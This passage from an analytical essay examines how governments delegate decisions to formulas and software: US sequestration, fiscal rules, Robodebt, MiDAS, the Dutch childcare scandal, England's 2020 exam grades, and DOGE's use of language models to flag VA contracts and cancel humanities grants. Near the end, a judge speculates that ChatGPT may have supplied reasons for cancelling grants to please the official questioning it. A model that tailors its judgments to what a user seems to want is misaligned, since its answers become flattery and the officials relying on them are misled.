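| Fiscal year | Cut ordered | Defence | Other programmes | Saving that survived | Actual deficit above target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $11.7 billion | 4.9% | 4.3% | $11.7 billion | $49 billion |
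| 1988 | $20.0 billion | 10.5% | 8.5% | None | $11 billion |
| 1990 | $16.1 billion | 4.3% | 5.3% | $4.6 billion | $120 billion |

Later legislation left only about a third of the $47.8 billion in ordered cuts in place. That figure understates the act's influence, because in 1987 Congress and the president replaced the sequester with a negotiated package that CBO expected to save $34 billion in its first year. The threat of automatic cuts may have pushed them to negotiate, as Gramm intended, but the stock market crash the day before Reagan issued the first order gave both sides another reason to do so.

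By October 1990, OMB expected a deficit of $147.3 billion against a target of $64 billion. The formula required cuts of 34.7% to defence and 31.6% to other unprotected programmes. Instead, President George H. W. Bush and Congress agreed on a five-year plan to reduce deficits by $500 billion. Their Budget Enforcement Act replaced the fixed targets with caps on the spending that Congress approves each year and a pay-as-you-go rule, which required Congress to offset the cost of new tax cuts and benefit increases. A recession that widened the deficit would no longer trigger cuts by itself.

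These controls stayed in force after the deficits ended. When the budget moved into surplus in the late 1990s, some in Congress wondered whether pay-as-you-go still applied, since its stated purpose referred only to laws that increase the deficit. The OMB director replied in 1999 that it did. A tool for reducing deficits was then used to protect a surplus. This looks like conversion, although the provision's wording about how to count costs supported his reading.

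Congress still refused to let the cuts happen. When pay-as-you-go would have required a $10.5 billion cut for fiscal year 2001, Congress told OMB to reset the running balance to zero. It did the same in December 2002 to prevent any later cuts, with wide support in both houses. The rule had formally survived the crisis, but no pay-as-you-go sequester took place in those years.

### The automatic cuts of 2011

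Congress returned to the sequester in 2011, during another dispute over the debt limit. The Budget Control Act set up a joint committee to find savings. If the committee failed, automatic cuts would follow, again divided equally between defence and other spending. As in 1985, the threat was supposed to produce a deal. The committee failed, and the cuts began in March 2013. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Origins of the Sequester* counts the 1986 cut as the only significant earlier one.

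Congress loosened the accompanying spending caps in 2013, 2015, 2018 and 2019, and they expired in 2021. A cut of up to 2% in Medicare payments was originally due to end that year too, but Congress repeatedly extended it. Congress suspended the cut during the pandemic and later restored it. Extending the cut counts as a future saving, which legislators can use to offset new spending, so they have a reason to keep it that has little to do with the original dispute.

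The ratchet effect fits the Medicare cut well but not the spending caps. It also fits the idea of the sequester. Congress let the old controls lapse after 2002, but when it next wanted to threaten itself with automatic cuts, it amended the 1985 act instead of designing something new. Legislators disliked such cuts each time, so Kingdon's account of ready-made proposals being attached to new problems seems to explain this reuse better than growing acceptance does.

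### Fiscal rules and their suspension

European governments have mostly delegated less. Their fiscal rules set lasting numerical limits on deficits, debt or spending, but usually let ministers and parliaments choose how to meet them. After the financial crisis, Germany added a limit on structural borrowing (borrowing adjusted for the economic cycle) to its constitution in 2009. In 2012, 25 EU members signed a treaty requiring similar national limits.

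Many fiscal rules have an escape clause, which lets a government exceed the limit in an emergency. The Business Post's *Pandemic tests resilience and credibility of fiscal rules* (2022), a reprint of an International Monetary Fund (IMF) article, reports that nearly 40% of economies with fiscal rules activated escape clauses during the pandemic, including the EU and the United Kingdom. Only 5% had done so during the global financial crisis. Germany suspended its limit each year from 2020 to 2023.

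The pandemic was an exceptionally large shock, and many countries had added escape clauses because governments often ignored the earlier, more rigid rules. The higher figure therefore does not necessarily mean that governments had become less willing to obey their rules. Lawfully suspending a rule under an escape clause may also damage it less than openly breaking it.

Escape clauses are a kind of emergency power, so their use in the pandemic offers some evidence on whether such powers lapse. Most did lapse legally. The EU, for instance, ended its general suspension of fiscal rules at the end of 2023. Budgets were slower to return to the rules' limits. In *Fiscal Guardrails against High Debt and Looming Spending Pressures*, Acalin, Alonso and colleagues (2025) used an updated IMF database covering 122 economies with fiscal rules. More than two-thirds of these countries had revised their rules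 since the pandemic began, but compliance often did not improve after the escape clauses expired, and it averaged only about 60%.

This resembles a ratchet in borrowing, since the deficits remained after the permission ended. But Acalin and colleagues note that many governments were breaking their rules before 2020. The comparison also includes no countries unaffected by the pandemic, so it cannot separate the effect of the emergency from that of ageing populations or already rising debts.

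Crises may also help to spread fiscal rules. In *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils*, Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) find that the number of countries with at least one rule has more than doubled since the beginning of the century. They cite Colombia and Brazil as countries that adopted rules after a crisis. Many European countries instead adopted theirs because of the Maastricht Treaty, and Chile wanted to stop its spending from following the price of its natural resources. The count is a poor guide to how far rules constrain budgets, because Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues' *Fiscal Rules Dataset* (2025) includes rules set out in law whether or not governments obey them.

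Governments have a financial reason to bind themselves more tightly. Acalin and colleagues estimate that budget rules with strong correction mechanisms, which set out in advance what must happen after a breach, lower the extra interest a government pays to borrow by 0.3 to 0.75 percentage points. Part of that difference could arise because the governments that adopt these mechanisms are already cautious and lenders would trust them anyway.

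### Why Congress could undo its formula

Congress found it fairly easy to undo its own delegation, partly because the formula was a public text. Members could see which programmes were exempt, estimate what a sequester would cost their voters, and raise the 1988 target by changing a number in a statute. An agency that wants a trained model to treat storm victims more leniently has to retrain the model or rewrite its instructions instead, then test whether its decisions have changed. Park's experiments suggest that new instructions sometimes have little effect.

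Congress had also kept the people and procedures it needed to make budgets itself. Its committees kept writing spending bills throughout the years of automatic cuts, so when the Supreme Court struck down the mechanism that triggered the cuts, members could vote on the same cuts within ten days. The appeals agency didn't have enough experienced people to fall back on because it had let most of its referees go.

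## Public inquiries into automated benefit decisions and exam grades

Between 2013 and 2020, governments in Australia, Michigan, the Netherlands and England applied automated systems to benefit recipients, parents and school leavers. These people had far less influence than members of Congress, who could read their formula and had the votes to change it. Courts and official investigators later examined the systems and documented in detail who knew about the errors and why officials did not act sooner.

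Australia has the fullest record. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which could compel evidence, heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 government documents. Its overview, in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), covers the scheme from a proposal in 2014 to the government's concession in court in 2019.

### Robodebt as a budget measure

The Australian government elected in 2013 had listed budget control and debt reduction as its second priority, and officials were looking for savings. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, already compared the incomes recipients declared with the yearly incomes their employers reported to the tax office. Where the two differed most, an official checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. The department reviewed about 20,000 files a year this way.

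In early 2015 the department proposed to act on 866,857 possible overpayments from three earlier financial years, which would have taken 43 years at the old pace. The government announced the measure in its May 2015 budget, as part of a package that it expected to save 1.7 billion Australian dollars over five years. Most of the savings were to come from this measure and depended on involving almost no officials. The government therefore partly created the shortage of staff by setting a target that its existing staff could not meet.

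Robodebt used an existing data-matching process for a new purpose, a clear example of conversion. A mismatch used to prompt an investigation, but under Robodebt it became enough to raise a debt if the recipient could not explain it. Two later budget updates also extended the scheme's scope from three financial years to eight without any change to social security law.

### How averaging invented debts

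Australian law based a person's benefit on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office usually had only a total for a longer period, often a whole year. The system divided that total evenly among the fortnights. If the average was higher than the recipient could earn without losing benefit, the system treated the difference as an overpayment.

A hypothetical worker earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses his job and receives a benefit of $500 in each of the next 13. He reports everything correctly. Recipients can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and each further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents. He earns nothing while receiving the benefit, so he owes nothing.

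His employer reports $26,000 for the year. Averaging assigns him $1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which he had no work. The system therefore calculates that his benefit should have been lower by

0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $450 a fortnight,

and over 13 fortnights this becomes a debt of $5,850. Robodebt also added a 10% penalty in many cases, which would bring the bill to $6,435.

Averaging also understates his earnings during the months he worked, but this doesn't cancel the error. A $500 benefit falls to zero once someone earns $1,100 a fortnight, so the last $900 of his $2,000 wage had no effect on his entitlement. Averaging moves much of that money into fortnights where it reduces his benefit. The average would have been right for someone who earned the same wage all year.

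Many benefit recipients don't have steady wages. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the Royal Commission, explains in Austaxpolicy that the method was especially unsuitable for students because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. A student who works full time over the summer and studies for the rest of the year earns in roughly the same pattern as the hypothetical worker.

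The worker could have cleared the debt by producing his payslips. Robodebt reversed the burden of proof, so recipients had to show they did not owe the money, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and some recipients had moved and never saw the letter. Officials had left the compliance division's telephone number off the letter to push people towards the website.

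In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people contacted the department, so it had reason to expect that averaging would settle most cases. Some people who did reply confirmed that their yearly total was correct without realising that the system would then average it. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme.

### Five years of legal warnings

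The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit policy, knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. Its lawyers advised in November 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. According to LSJ, a legal magazine, the Royal Commission found no evidence that this advice reached the payments department at the time, but Social Services raised its concerns repeatedly in January and February 2015. A brief to ministers in February stated that the measure would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, agreed that officials should develop the proposal and work on the legal changes it needed.

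By 3 March the paper for cabinet stated that no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging, and it claimed that the way officials assessed income would not change. Yet it proposed the same 866,857 reviews and expected to save $1.1 billion, down from an earlier estimate of $1.2 billion. Leaving out averaging avoided a debate over legislation. The Royal Commission noted that Parliament would have had to change the basis of people's past entitlements retrospectively, which would certainly have met opposition.

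The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) later examined how this happened and found that Mark Withnell, a senior official in the payments department, had deliberately misled colleagues in the policy department by telling them that the scheme would not involve averaging. The anti-corruption commission was not satisfied that he had meant to mislead the cabinet committee, because other officials might by then have persuaded him that no legislation was necessary. The Royal Commission, by contrast, had not found it credible that anyone closely involved could have believed legislation was no longer needed.

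The next chance to stop Robodebt came soon after the full online launch in September 2016, when the department began sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as the files it used to check in a year. By January 2017 the press had published many accounts of false debts, and reporters had linked the scheme to a young man's suicide. The national council of welfare organisations had written to the minister explaining what was wrong with averaging. Ministers defended the scheme and criticised the people who complained.

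The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, began an inquiry. The policy department sent him a new legal opinion that allowed averaging "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case to support it. When he pressed for earlier advice, the department sent him the 2014 opinion and an untrue explanation that the payments department had since changed the scheme to resolve the problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official in the policy department, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman or tried to. The Ombudsman's April 2017 report concluded that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers cited the report to answer critics for the next two years, which gave them some of the protection from blame that a fixed procedure can offer.

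A tribunal that heard appeals from benefit recipients did better in individual cases. Several of its members cancelled debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. The payments department corrected those cases without appealing, but it kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients could not easily learn that the argument had worked.

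In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave the policy department a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, but nobody finalised it. Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* notes that the department's most senior official said she learned of the draft only in November 2019. The Royal Commission criticised the common practice of leaving unwelcome advice in draft.

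Officials who knew about the error had reasons not to act, and others with the power to stop the scheme received false or incomplete information. The verification gap explains little of this history, because a clerk could have checked the hypothetical worker's debt in minutes and several lawyers correctly identified the error.

### The concession and its cost

Two welfare recipients took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, *Masterton*, government lawyers warned that averaging had no legal basis. The department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule. It also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior courtroom lawyer, who confirmed in September that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. The government then conceded the second case, *Amato*. On 19 November 2019, three years and two months after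 the full online launch, a minister announced that the department would stop raising debts based solely on averaging.

The government later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. The scheme had fallen far short of its promised savings, partly because the website worked so badly that the department had to hire many temporary staff to answer questions. By September 2019, before the refunds, the government had spent $606 million to recover $785 million.

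Compensation took much longer. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a class action settlement that the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes as interest on money the government should not have taken. The claimants' lawyers challenged that settlement after the Royal Commission uncovered evidence of officials' misconduct. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the court approved a further $475 million on 23 June 2026, and that the lawyers expected to finish the simpler payments by March 2027. Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, reports about 125,000 registered claimants, which works out at an average of $3,800 each. She also reports that about 450,000 people were affected and that the total cost to the government was more than $2.4 billion.

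Few individuals faced serious consequences. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* found serious corrupt conduct by Withnell and Wilson, but not by the other four people the Royal Commission had referred, including Morrison. The Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer anyone for prosecution, because much of the evidence against the two officials would have been inadmissible in a criminal trial.

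The Australian Government accepted, at least in principle, 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations, including one to publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that outside experts could examine them. In 2026 the Ombudsman publicly criticised a newer system, already in use, that determines how much support older people receive at home. UA.News' *Омбудсман Австралії назвав алгоритм оцінки догляду за літніми несправедливим*, a Ukrainian summary of coverage in the *Guardian*, reports that assessors could not change the algorithm's result even when they thought it clinically wrong. The Ombudsman also found that the responsible department had not followed the Royal Commission's recommendations on transparency.

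### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan had made a similar mistake before Robodebt began. The 2008 recession left the state's unemployment fund owing the federal government more than $3 billion, and its benefits agency still used an ageing computer system. In October 2013 the agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which processed claims and searched old ones for fraud.

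The federal appeals court ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019) describes how claimants said the system worked. If an employer's records seemed to conflict with a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud without any official reading the file.

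MiDAS also spread earnings evenly over a three-month period. Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a week for six weeks, loses her job, and then correctly reports no earnings for seven weeks while she receives $300 a week in benefits. Spreading her $6,000 over 13 weeks makes it look as if she earned about $462 every week. Robodebt would have billed someone like her for an overpayment, but MiDAS could also treat her truthful reports as lies. Michigan could then demand the $2,100 back with a penalty of four times that amount, for a total of $10,500 before interest, and collect it from her wages and tax refunds.

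Agency managers could have required an official to check each finding, and they eventually did. Claimants could appeal, but many learned of the accusation only after the deadline, when the state began taking their money. A union and several claimants sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings that autumn, about two years after the system launched.

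In 2017 the agency reported the results of its own review. Of the 40,195 fraud findings the computer had made alone, 85% were wrong, compared with 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part. Together, that is roughly 44,000 false findings. Human review seems to have helped, although the comparison is unreliable if staff handled different kinds of cases. It did not help enough, since the staff involved still approved thousands of false accusations.

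Claimants received no compensation when the automated findings stopped. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled only in 2022, in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, that they could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights. A $20 million settlement followed.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Software played a smaller part in the Dutch case than short accounts often suggest. After Dutch television reported in 2013 that a criminal gang had brought people from Bulgaria to claim benefits they were not entitled to, members of parliament pressed for tougher action against fraud. The tax authority, which paid childcare benefits in advance and checked them afterwards, set up teams to investigate childcare agencies and the parents who used them.

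The Dutch tax authority also began using a statistical model to score childcare benefit applications for risk. Officials manually reviewed the applications with the highest scores and decided what happened to the families. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model treated lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor, and how officials received no explanation of why it had selected a particular family.

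Most of the financial harm came from how officials and judges read the law. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves, and if they could not prove that they had paid all of their share, the tax authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit. For example, a hypothetical family that received €9,000 and was missing a receipt for €200 would owe the full €9,000. Officials could also label such parents as fraudsters and refuse them a repayment plan.

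Several institutions could have ended this practice. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly towards a large group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors ignored it. That August the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of the same group. The country's highest administrative court had the clearest power to stop the reclaims, but for years it held that the law required the authority to reclaim the full amount. It changed its interpretation in October 2019, after journalists and a few members of parliament pursued the matter.

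*Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch parliamentary committee, blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. By then, the government had estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, and the number it recognised as victims later grew. Some families lost their homes.

Random selection would have spread the investigations more fairly than the risk model did, but a family with a missing receipt would still have lost its entire benefit. The case is therefore weak evidence that delegation to software caused the harm. It does show that human review offers little protection if the reviewers apply an unreasonable rule.

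### England's 2020 exam grades

In March 2020 the Covid-19 pandemic, an external shock, led the British government to close schools in England and cancel the summer exams. Universities still needed grades by August to decide whom to admit. Teachers predicted each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject, but ministers expected the predictions to be too generous and asked the exam regulator, Ofqual, to keep the national results close to those of earlier years.

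For large classes, Ofqual's model made little use of teachers' predicted grades. It started with a school's recent results in the subject, adjusted them for how the new students had done in earlier exams, and assigned the resulting grades to students in rank order. If a school had 25 students in a subject and its record implied that 4% should fail, the lowest-ranked student failed, even if her teacher had predicted a C. The ranking method was unreliable for very small classes, so Ofqual used the teachers' predictions instead. This benefited students at private schools, which had more of these small classes.

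Ministers and Ofqual could have changed course before the results came out. A parliamentary committee had raised concerns about fairness in July. Scotland had used a similar approach, published its results on 4 August and abandoned its adjustments a week later. England still published its results on 13 August. Nearly 40% of A-level grades, about 280,000, were lower than teachers had predicted. Students protested, and some had already lost university places. On 17 August the government announced that students would receive their teachers' grades unless the model had given them a higher one.

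The new grades were not necessarily more accurate. About 38% of A-level results were in the top two grades, up from about 25% the year before, and universities had to find room for many more students than planned. But teachers had at least judged each student individually, whereas the model could not identify an exceptional student at a weak school if nobody there had recently done as well.

### Four days or several years

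The table compares how long each government took to stop applying its rule to new cases. Refunds and compensation took longer.

| System | Pressure | People or results affected | Time to reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Promised budget savings | About 450,000 people | 3 years and 2 months |
| MiDAS | Fund in debt, search for fraud | About 44,000 false findings | About 2 years |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Political demand to stop fraud | At least 26,000 parents | About 6 years |
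| England's exam grades | Cancelled exams | About 280,000 lowered results | 4 days |

Part of the explanation is that the harm in England affected a large group of people on a single morning, and they could identify one another. Students knew what their schools had expected and could compare results with classmates. Ministers and journalists listened to some of their parents and teachers. People received Robodebt notices individually, by contrast, often years after the events concerned, and the notices implied that they had taken public money dishonestly.

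The number of people affected and the publicity cannot be the whole explanation, though. At 20,000 notices a week, Robodebt needed 14 weeks to reach as many people as there were lowered grades in England. The press covered its errors heavily within four months of the full launch, but the government kept it going for almost three more years.

It was also much easier for the British government to change course. Ofqual already had the teachers' grades on file, so it could replace the model's grades immediately. Higher grades created problems for universities but cost the Treasury little. The Australian government would have had to give up savings already counted in its budget, refund what it had collected, and return to manual checks for which it lacked staff. Students also had an urgent deadline, because a correction in November would have come too late for most university places. Four cases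 are too few to tell how much each difference mattered, but I'd guess that having a replacement ready mattered more than most accounts of the protests suggest.

The cases give mixed support to the five predictions. Only England's system followed directly from a sudden external shock, and it did not last beyond the summer. In Australia, the original plan removed most human review, so review did not decline gradually as officials came to trust the system. Reversal came largely from outside the agency in all four cases, but inquiries are a poor way to test that prediction because they usually follow public scandals. If the policy department's 2014 advice had stopped Robodebt, no Royal Commission would have recorded that the safeguard worked.

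These systems were also much simpler than a language model. Averaging made the same mistake in every file, so a single court declaration could discredit hundreds of thousands of debts. A language model that misread different files in different ways would be harder to challenge through a single case, because the government could argue that each error was exceptional.

Publicity also determines which errors receive an inquiry. For more than 30 years, Australian officials used another unlawful method, called income apportionment. When a pay period did not match the benefit fortnight, they spread the earnings on the payslip across the days it covered. The Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 45, 2025-26* reports that this could have affected debts of $4.4 billion raised against more than 3 million people. The departments discovered the problem in late 2020. This time the government did not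 cancel all the debts. In December 2025 Parliament retrospectively made the old calculations lawful and, as the Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 16, 2025-26* explains, set up a scheme to pay people with affected debts. Robodebt's designers had avoided asking Parliament for this kind of retrospective change.

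## Spending decisions made with language models in the United States, 2025 and 2026

Robodebt and MiDAS each applied one formula to every file. In 2025, US officials began using language models to help choose which public spending to cut, a task that used to require someone to read contracts and grant applications. These officials worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit that President Trump created that January and Elon Musk initially ran. Two of their projects are unusually well documented because one programmer published his code and a lawsuit forced other DOGE staff to testify under oath.

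Both projects took place under an order Trump issued on 26 February 2025. It gave agency heads 30 days to review their existing contracts and grants with DOGE's help and, where the law allowed, to cancel or change them to cut spending or advance his policies.

### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 hospitals and has about 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in government or health care, started work there for DOGE on 17 March, 11 days before the deadline. He wrote the first version of a contract-sorting tool the next day, with coding help from an AI system, according to ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom that obtained his code and some of its results.

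Lavingia said that nobody could review so many contracts by hand in 30 days, which may be an exaggeration. At an hour per contract, the work would have taken about 500 people the whole month. The VA had nearly 500,000 employees, though most worked in hospitals and clinics, and few would have known much about contracts.

Lavingia's tool sent each contract to a language model twice. The model first extracted details such as the contract's total value, then judged whether the contract was "munchable", his word for one the VA could cancel. Both times it received only the first 10,000 characters, about 2,500 words, which in a government contract are mostly summary information. OpenAI had models that could take more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the VA had already signed a contract for.

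GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025) describes how the prompt, the written instructions to the model, ranked contracts by their distance from patients. Direct patient care, such as bedside nursing, was not munchable, and neither were consultants whose work the VA could not do itself. Diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes were munchable, as was anything "multiple layers removed" from veterans' care. Lavingia did not define DEI, "core medical/benefits" or a "necessary consultant". He also asked the model to judge whether prices were reasonable without telling it what the government normally pays.

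The model flagged internet service for VA offices because an internet connection is several steps away from a patient. It also classed a contract to maintain ceiling lifts as munchable, although hospital staff use the lifts to move patients safely. The model had recorded every detail of that contract as "not found", and its output cited a lack of evidence of direct clinical support. Missing evidence counted against whoever stood to lose the money, as it did when Robodebt demanded old payslips.

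The model also produced a value of $34 million for each of about 1,100 contracts, or more than $37 billion in total. Some were worth as little as $35,000. The correct figures were in a public database, so extracting them from the text was unnecessary. Lavingia said that VA staff later corrected these errors.

Staff would have found it harder to correct a bias in how the prompt was revised. ProPublica found that wherever the prompt had been clarified because of earlier mistakes, the tool had been flagging too few contracts. Lavingia thought one such clarification probably came from a session in which a DOGE colleague complained that the tool was not aggressive enough. If a programmer corrects only for flagging too few contracts, each new version will tend to flag more, whether or not it is more accurate.

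The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. By June 2025, ProPublica had confirmed that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments. The department said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts in total, while ProPublica reports that Democrats on the Senate's veterans committee counted 655.

The known overlap of two dozen contracts is too small to show that the list had much influence. If the VA had chosen 655 of its 76,000 contracts at random, about 17 would have been on a list of 2,000. The real overlap could be far larger, because the department gave Congress incomplete lists and reporters had to check the flagged contracts themselves.

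It is also unclear how carefully anyone reviewed the list. Lavingia said that he put the "munchable" contracts at the top and gave the list to VA employees, and that no contract ended "without human review". The department's press secretary described several rounds of review by career experts, contracting officials and senior leaders. But employees told ProPublica that the process was so opaque they could not see who made the final decisions.

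The most detailed evidence about staff review comes from a round of DOGE cuts before Lavingia arrived. One employee recalled having only a few hours to justify keeping a contract, and an internal email limited the justification to one sentence of no more than 255 characters, or roughly 40 words. A contract in that round was likely to end unless someone defended it quickly. If the VA handled Lavingia's list the same way, an expert who knew what a ceiling lift was for could have saved that contract, but only if the request reached her in time.

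### How ChatGPT classified humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, pays for research, archives, museums and documentaries. According to Judge Colleen McMahon's (2026) *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, expert panels, the agency's staff and a national council normally assess each application before the chair decides, and chairs have followed the council's advice more than 90% of the time. A former acting chair could recall only a couple of cancelled grants in about two decades at the agency.

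In January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to stop funding DEI and what he called "gender ideology". The endowment's staff rated every grant awarded since January 2021 by its connection to these subjects, as high, medium, low or not applicable. On 13 March the endowment sent the ratings to Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two DOGE employees in their twenties who had not previously worked in government or managed grants.

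Fox then gave ChatGPT the short descriptions of the 1,162 grants that staff had rated "not applicable". The American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes his prompt in full. He asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and told the model to begin with yes or no and explain the answer in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he testified that he did not know how the model interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

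ChatGPT was asked whether projects "relate at all" to diversity or inclusion, a test that almost anything can meet. It answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, and for an edition of ancient Roman laws because it would help people understand Roman history and law. It also answered yes for a whaling museum, because the museum wanted its new exhibition to be "inclusive", and for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans, but no for a reading programme for veterans in West Texas.

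Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings into a list of 1,057 "DEI" grants. The acting chair, Michael McDonald, received the list without learning that ChatGPT had written many of the reasons in it. On 1 April he emailed Fox that DOGE should continue funding for any grant whose stated reason showed no DEI component, but added, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the recommendation, and DOGE staff sent out the cancellation notices with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

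The two men had also turned to the remaining grants from the Biden years, which neither ChatGPT nor the agency's staff had linked to DEI. Altogether they cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, and left about 40 in place.

Nearly all the grants were cancelled, so it is hard to say how much ChatGPT's answers affected the outcome. Most of the grants it classified as DEI would probably have ended anyway. The classification did matter if McDonald wanted to save a grant, since, according to Cavanaugh's testimony, a DEI grant could not be on the list of grants to keep. Otherwise, the model mainly produced hundreds of reasons that looked like the results of a review. McDonald kept the formal authority to end grants, but two DOGE employees held that authority in practice, and the software seems to have had little.

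### What the court decided

Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several grant holders sued in May 2025. On 7 May 2026, Judge McMahon ruled for them on every claim she decided.

McMahon found that DOGE had no legal authority to end the grants. Congress had given the endowment's chair the power to award them, acting with the council's advice, and no statute gave DOGE any role. In another case, government lawyers had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory". McMahon concluded from the emails and testimony that DOGE had made the decisions and that McDonald's signature was a "fig leaf".

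McMahon also held that the cancellations violated the constitutional right to free speech. She reasoned that the grants support private expression, so officials could not withdraw them out of dislike for the views they associated with DEI, although a government can choose its own message and Congress can limit what a programme pays for. She reached the same conclusion about grants that DOGE cancelled because they dated from the Biden administration.

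Her remaining ground was equal protection, which bars the government from treating people differently because of characteristics such as race or religion without a very strong justification. Before using ChatGPT, Fox searched the grant descriptions for words including "Gay", "Tribal" and "Immigrants". ChatGPT then gave reasons such as a project's focus on a Black lawyer or on Jewish writers. When asked why a documentary about an 1873 massacre of Black Americans counted as DEI, Fox replied, "It's focused on a singular race."

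None of these grounds makes it unlawful for an agency to use a language model. If Fox and Cavanaugh had spent a week on every application, they would still have had no authority to cancel the grants, and a handwritten list based on the same criteria would have raised the same constitutional problems.

The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. Judge McMahon answered that the classifications were the government's own, because DOGE staff had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government could not point to any case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT's reasoning and kept the grant. Her rejection of the government's argument affected the outcome by removing a defence.

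She also suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred from Fox's repeated requests that he wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please him. That would be sycophancy, but it is speculation. ChatGPT did answer no for some grants, and nobody seems to have tested whether its answers would change if it were given the same descriptions with a more neutral question.

McMahon did not decide whether an official with proper authority and a lawful purpose may rely on one-sentence answers from a chatbot, which is the legal question that would matter most to other agencies. US courts can set aside an agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency did not reason properly. The plaintiffs originally made this claim, but McMahon declined to take jurisdiction over it.

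ChatGPT's mistakes varied from grant to grant, but a single case overturned more than 1,400 decisions because the plaintiffs challenged who made the decisions and what those people were looking for, which were the same for every grant. Irene Walsh could not use the same argument. Her examiner has the authority to refuse her claim, and an examiner who overlooks a text message on page 41 isn't discriminating against her because of her views or race.

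The lawsuit also revealed the use of ChatGPT. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record, and none of them mentioned AI. After McMahon ordered a fuller search, the government produced about 3,700 more. McDonald, the head of the agency, testified that he had not known about the use of ChatGPT, so asking him would not have revealed it.

### Restoring the grants

Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026) notes that McMahon had already frozen the cancellations in July 2025. Her final order requires the government to withdraw every notice and restore the grants. The Authors Guild reports that the order covers about 1,400 grant holders. The government appealed on 6 July 2026, but the American Council of Learned Societies told its members that the government must comply in the meantime. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's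 *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* reports that the endowment has begun restoring the grants.

Restoring a cancelled grant does not give the recipient back the time it was meant to pay for. Katalin Balog, a philosopher at Rutgers University–Newark, had a $60,000 fellowship for 2025. She said its terms required her to take leave from teaching. DOGE cancelled the unpaid part in April 2025, and the final ruling came four months after the year ended.

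The agency that will run the restored grants has also lost people who used to manage them, and a court can reinstate grants more easily than it can restore staff. McMahon had dismissed the plaintiffs' claims about staff cuts and closed programmes in 2025, and a separate appeal on office closures and programme cuts was due for argument on 29 May 2026, according to the American Council of Learned Societies (2026).

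### A deadline the government set itself

No shock from outside the government prompted either project. In the notices to grant holders, DOGE staff wrote that "exceptional circumstances" made the usual notification process impossible, but the only circumstances they identified were the president's orders and priorities. Fox had told McDonald on 31 March that he and Cavanaugh were "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a "time pressure tactic".

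The two cases are weak evidence that shocks cause governments to delegate. The cancelled humanities grants came to less than 0.01% of the 2025 federal deficit, which was about $1.8 trillion. Even if the federal debt counts as a lasting crisis, saving that amount three weeks sooner could not have mattered to the budget.

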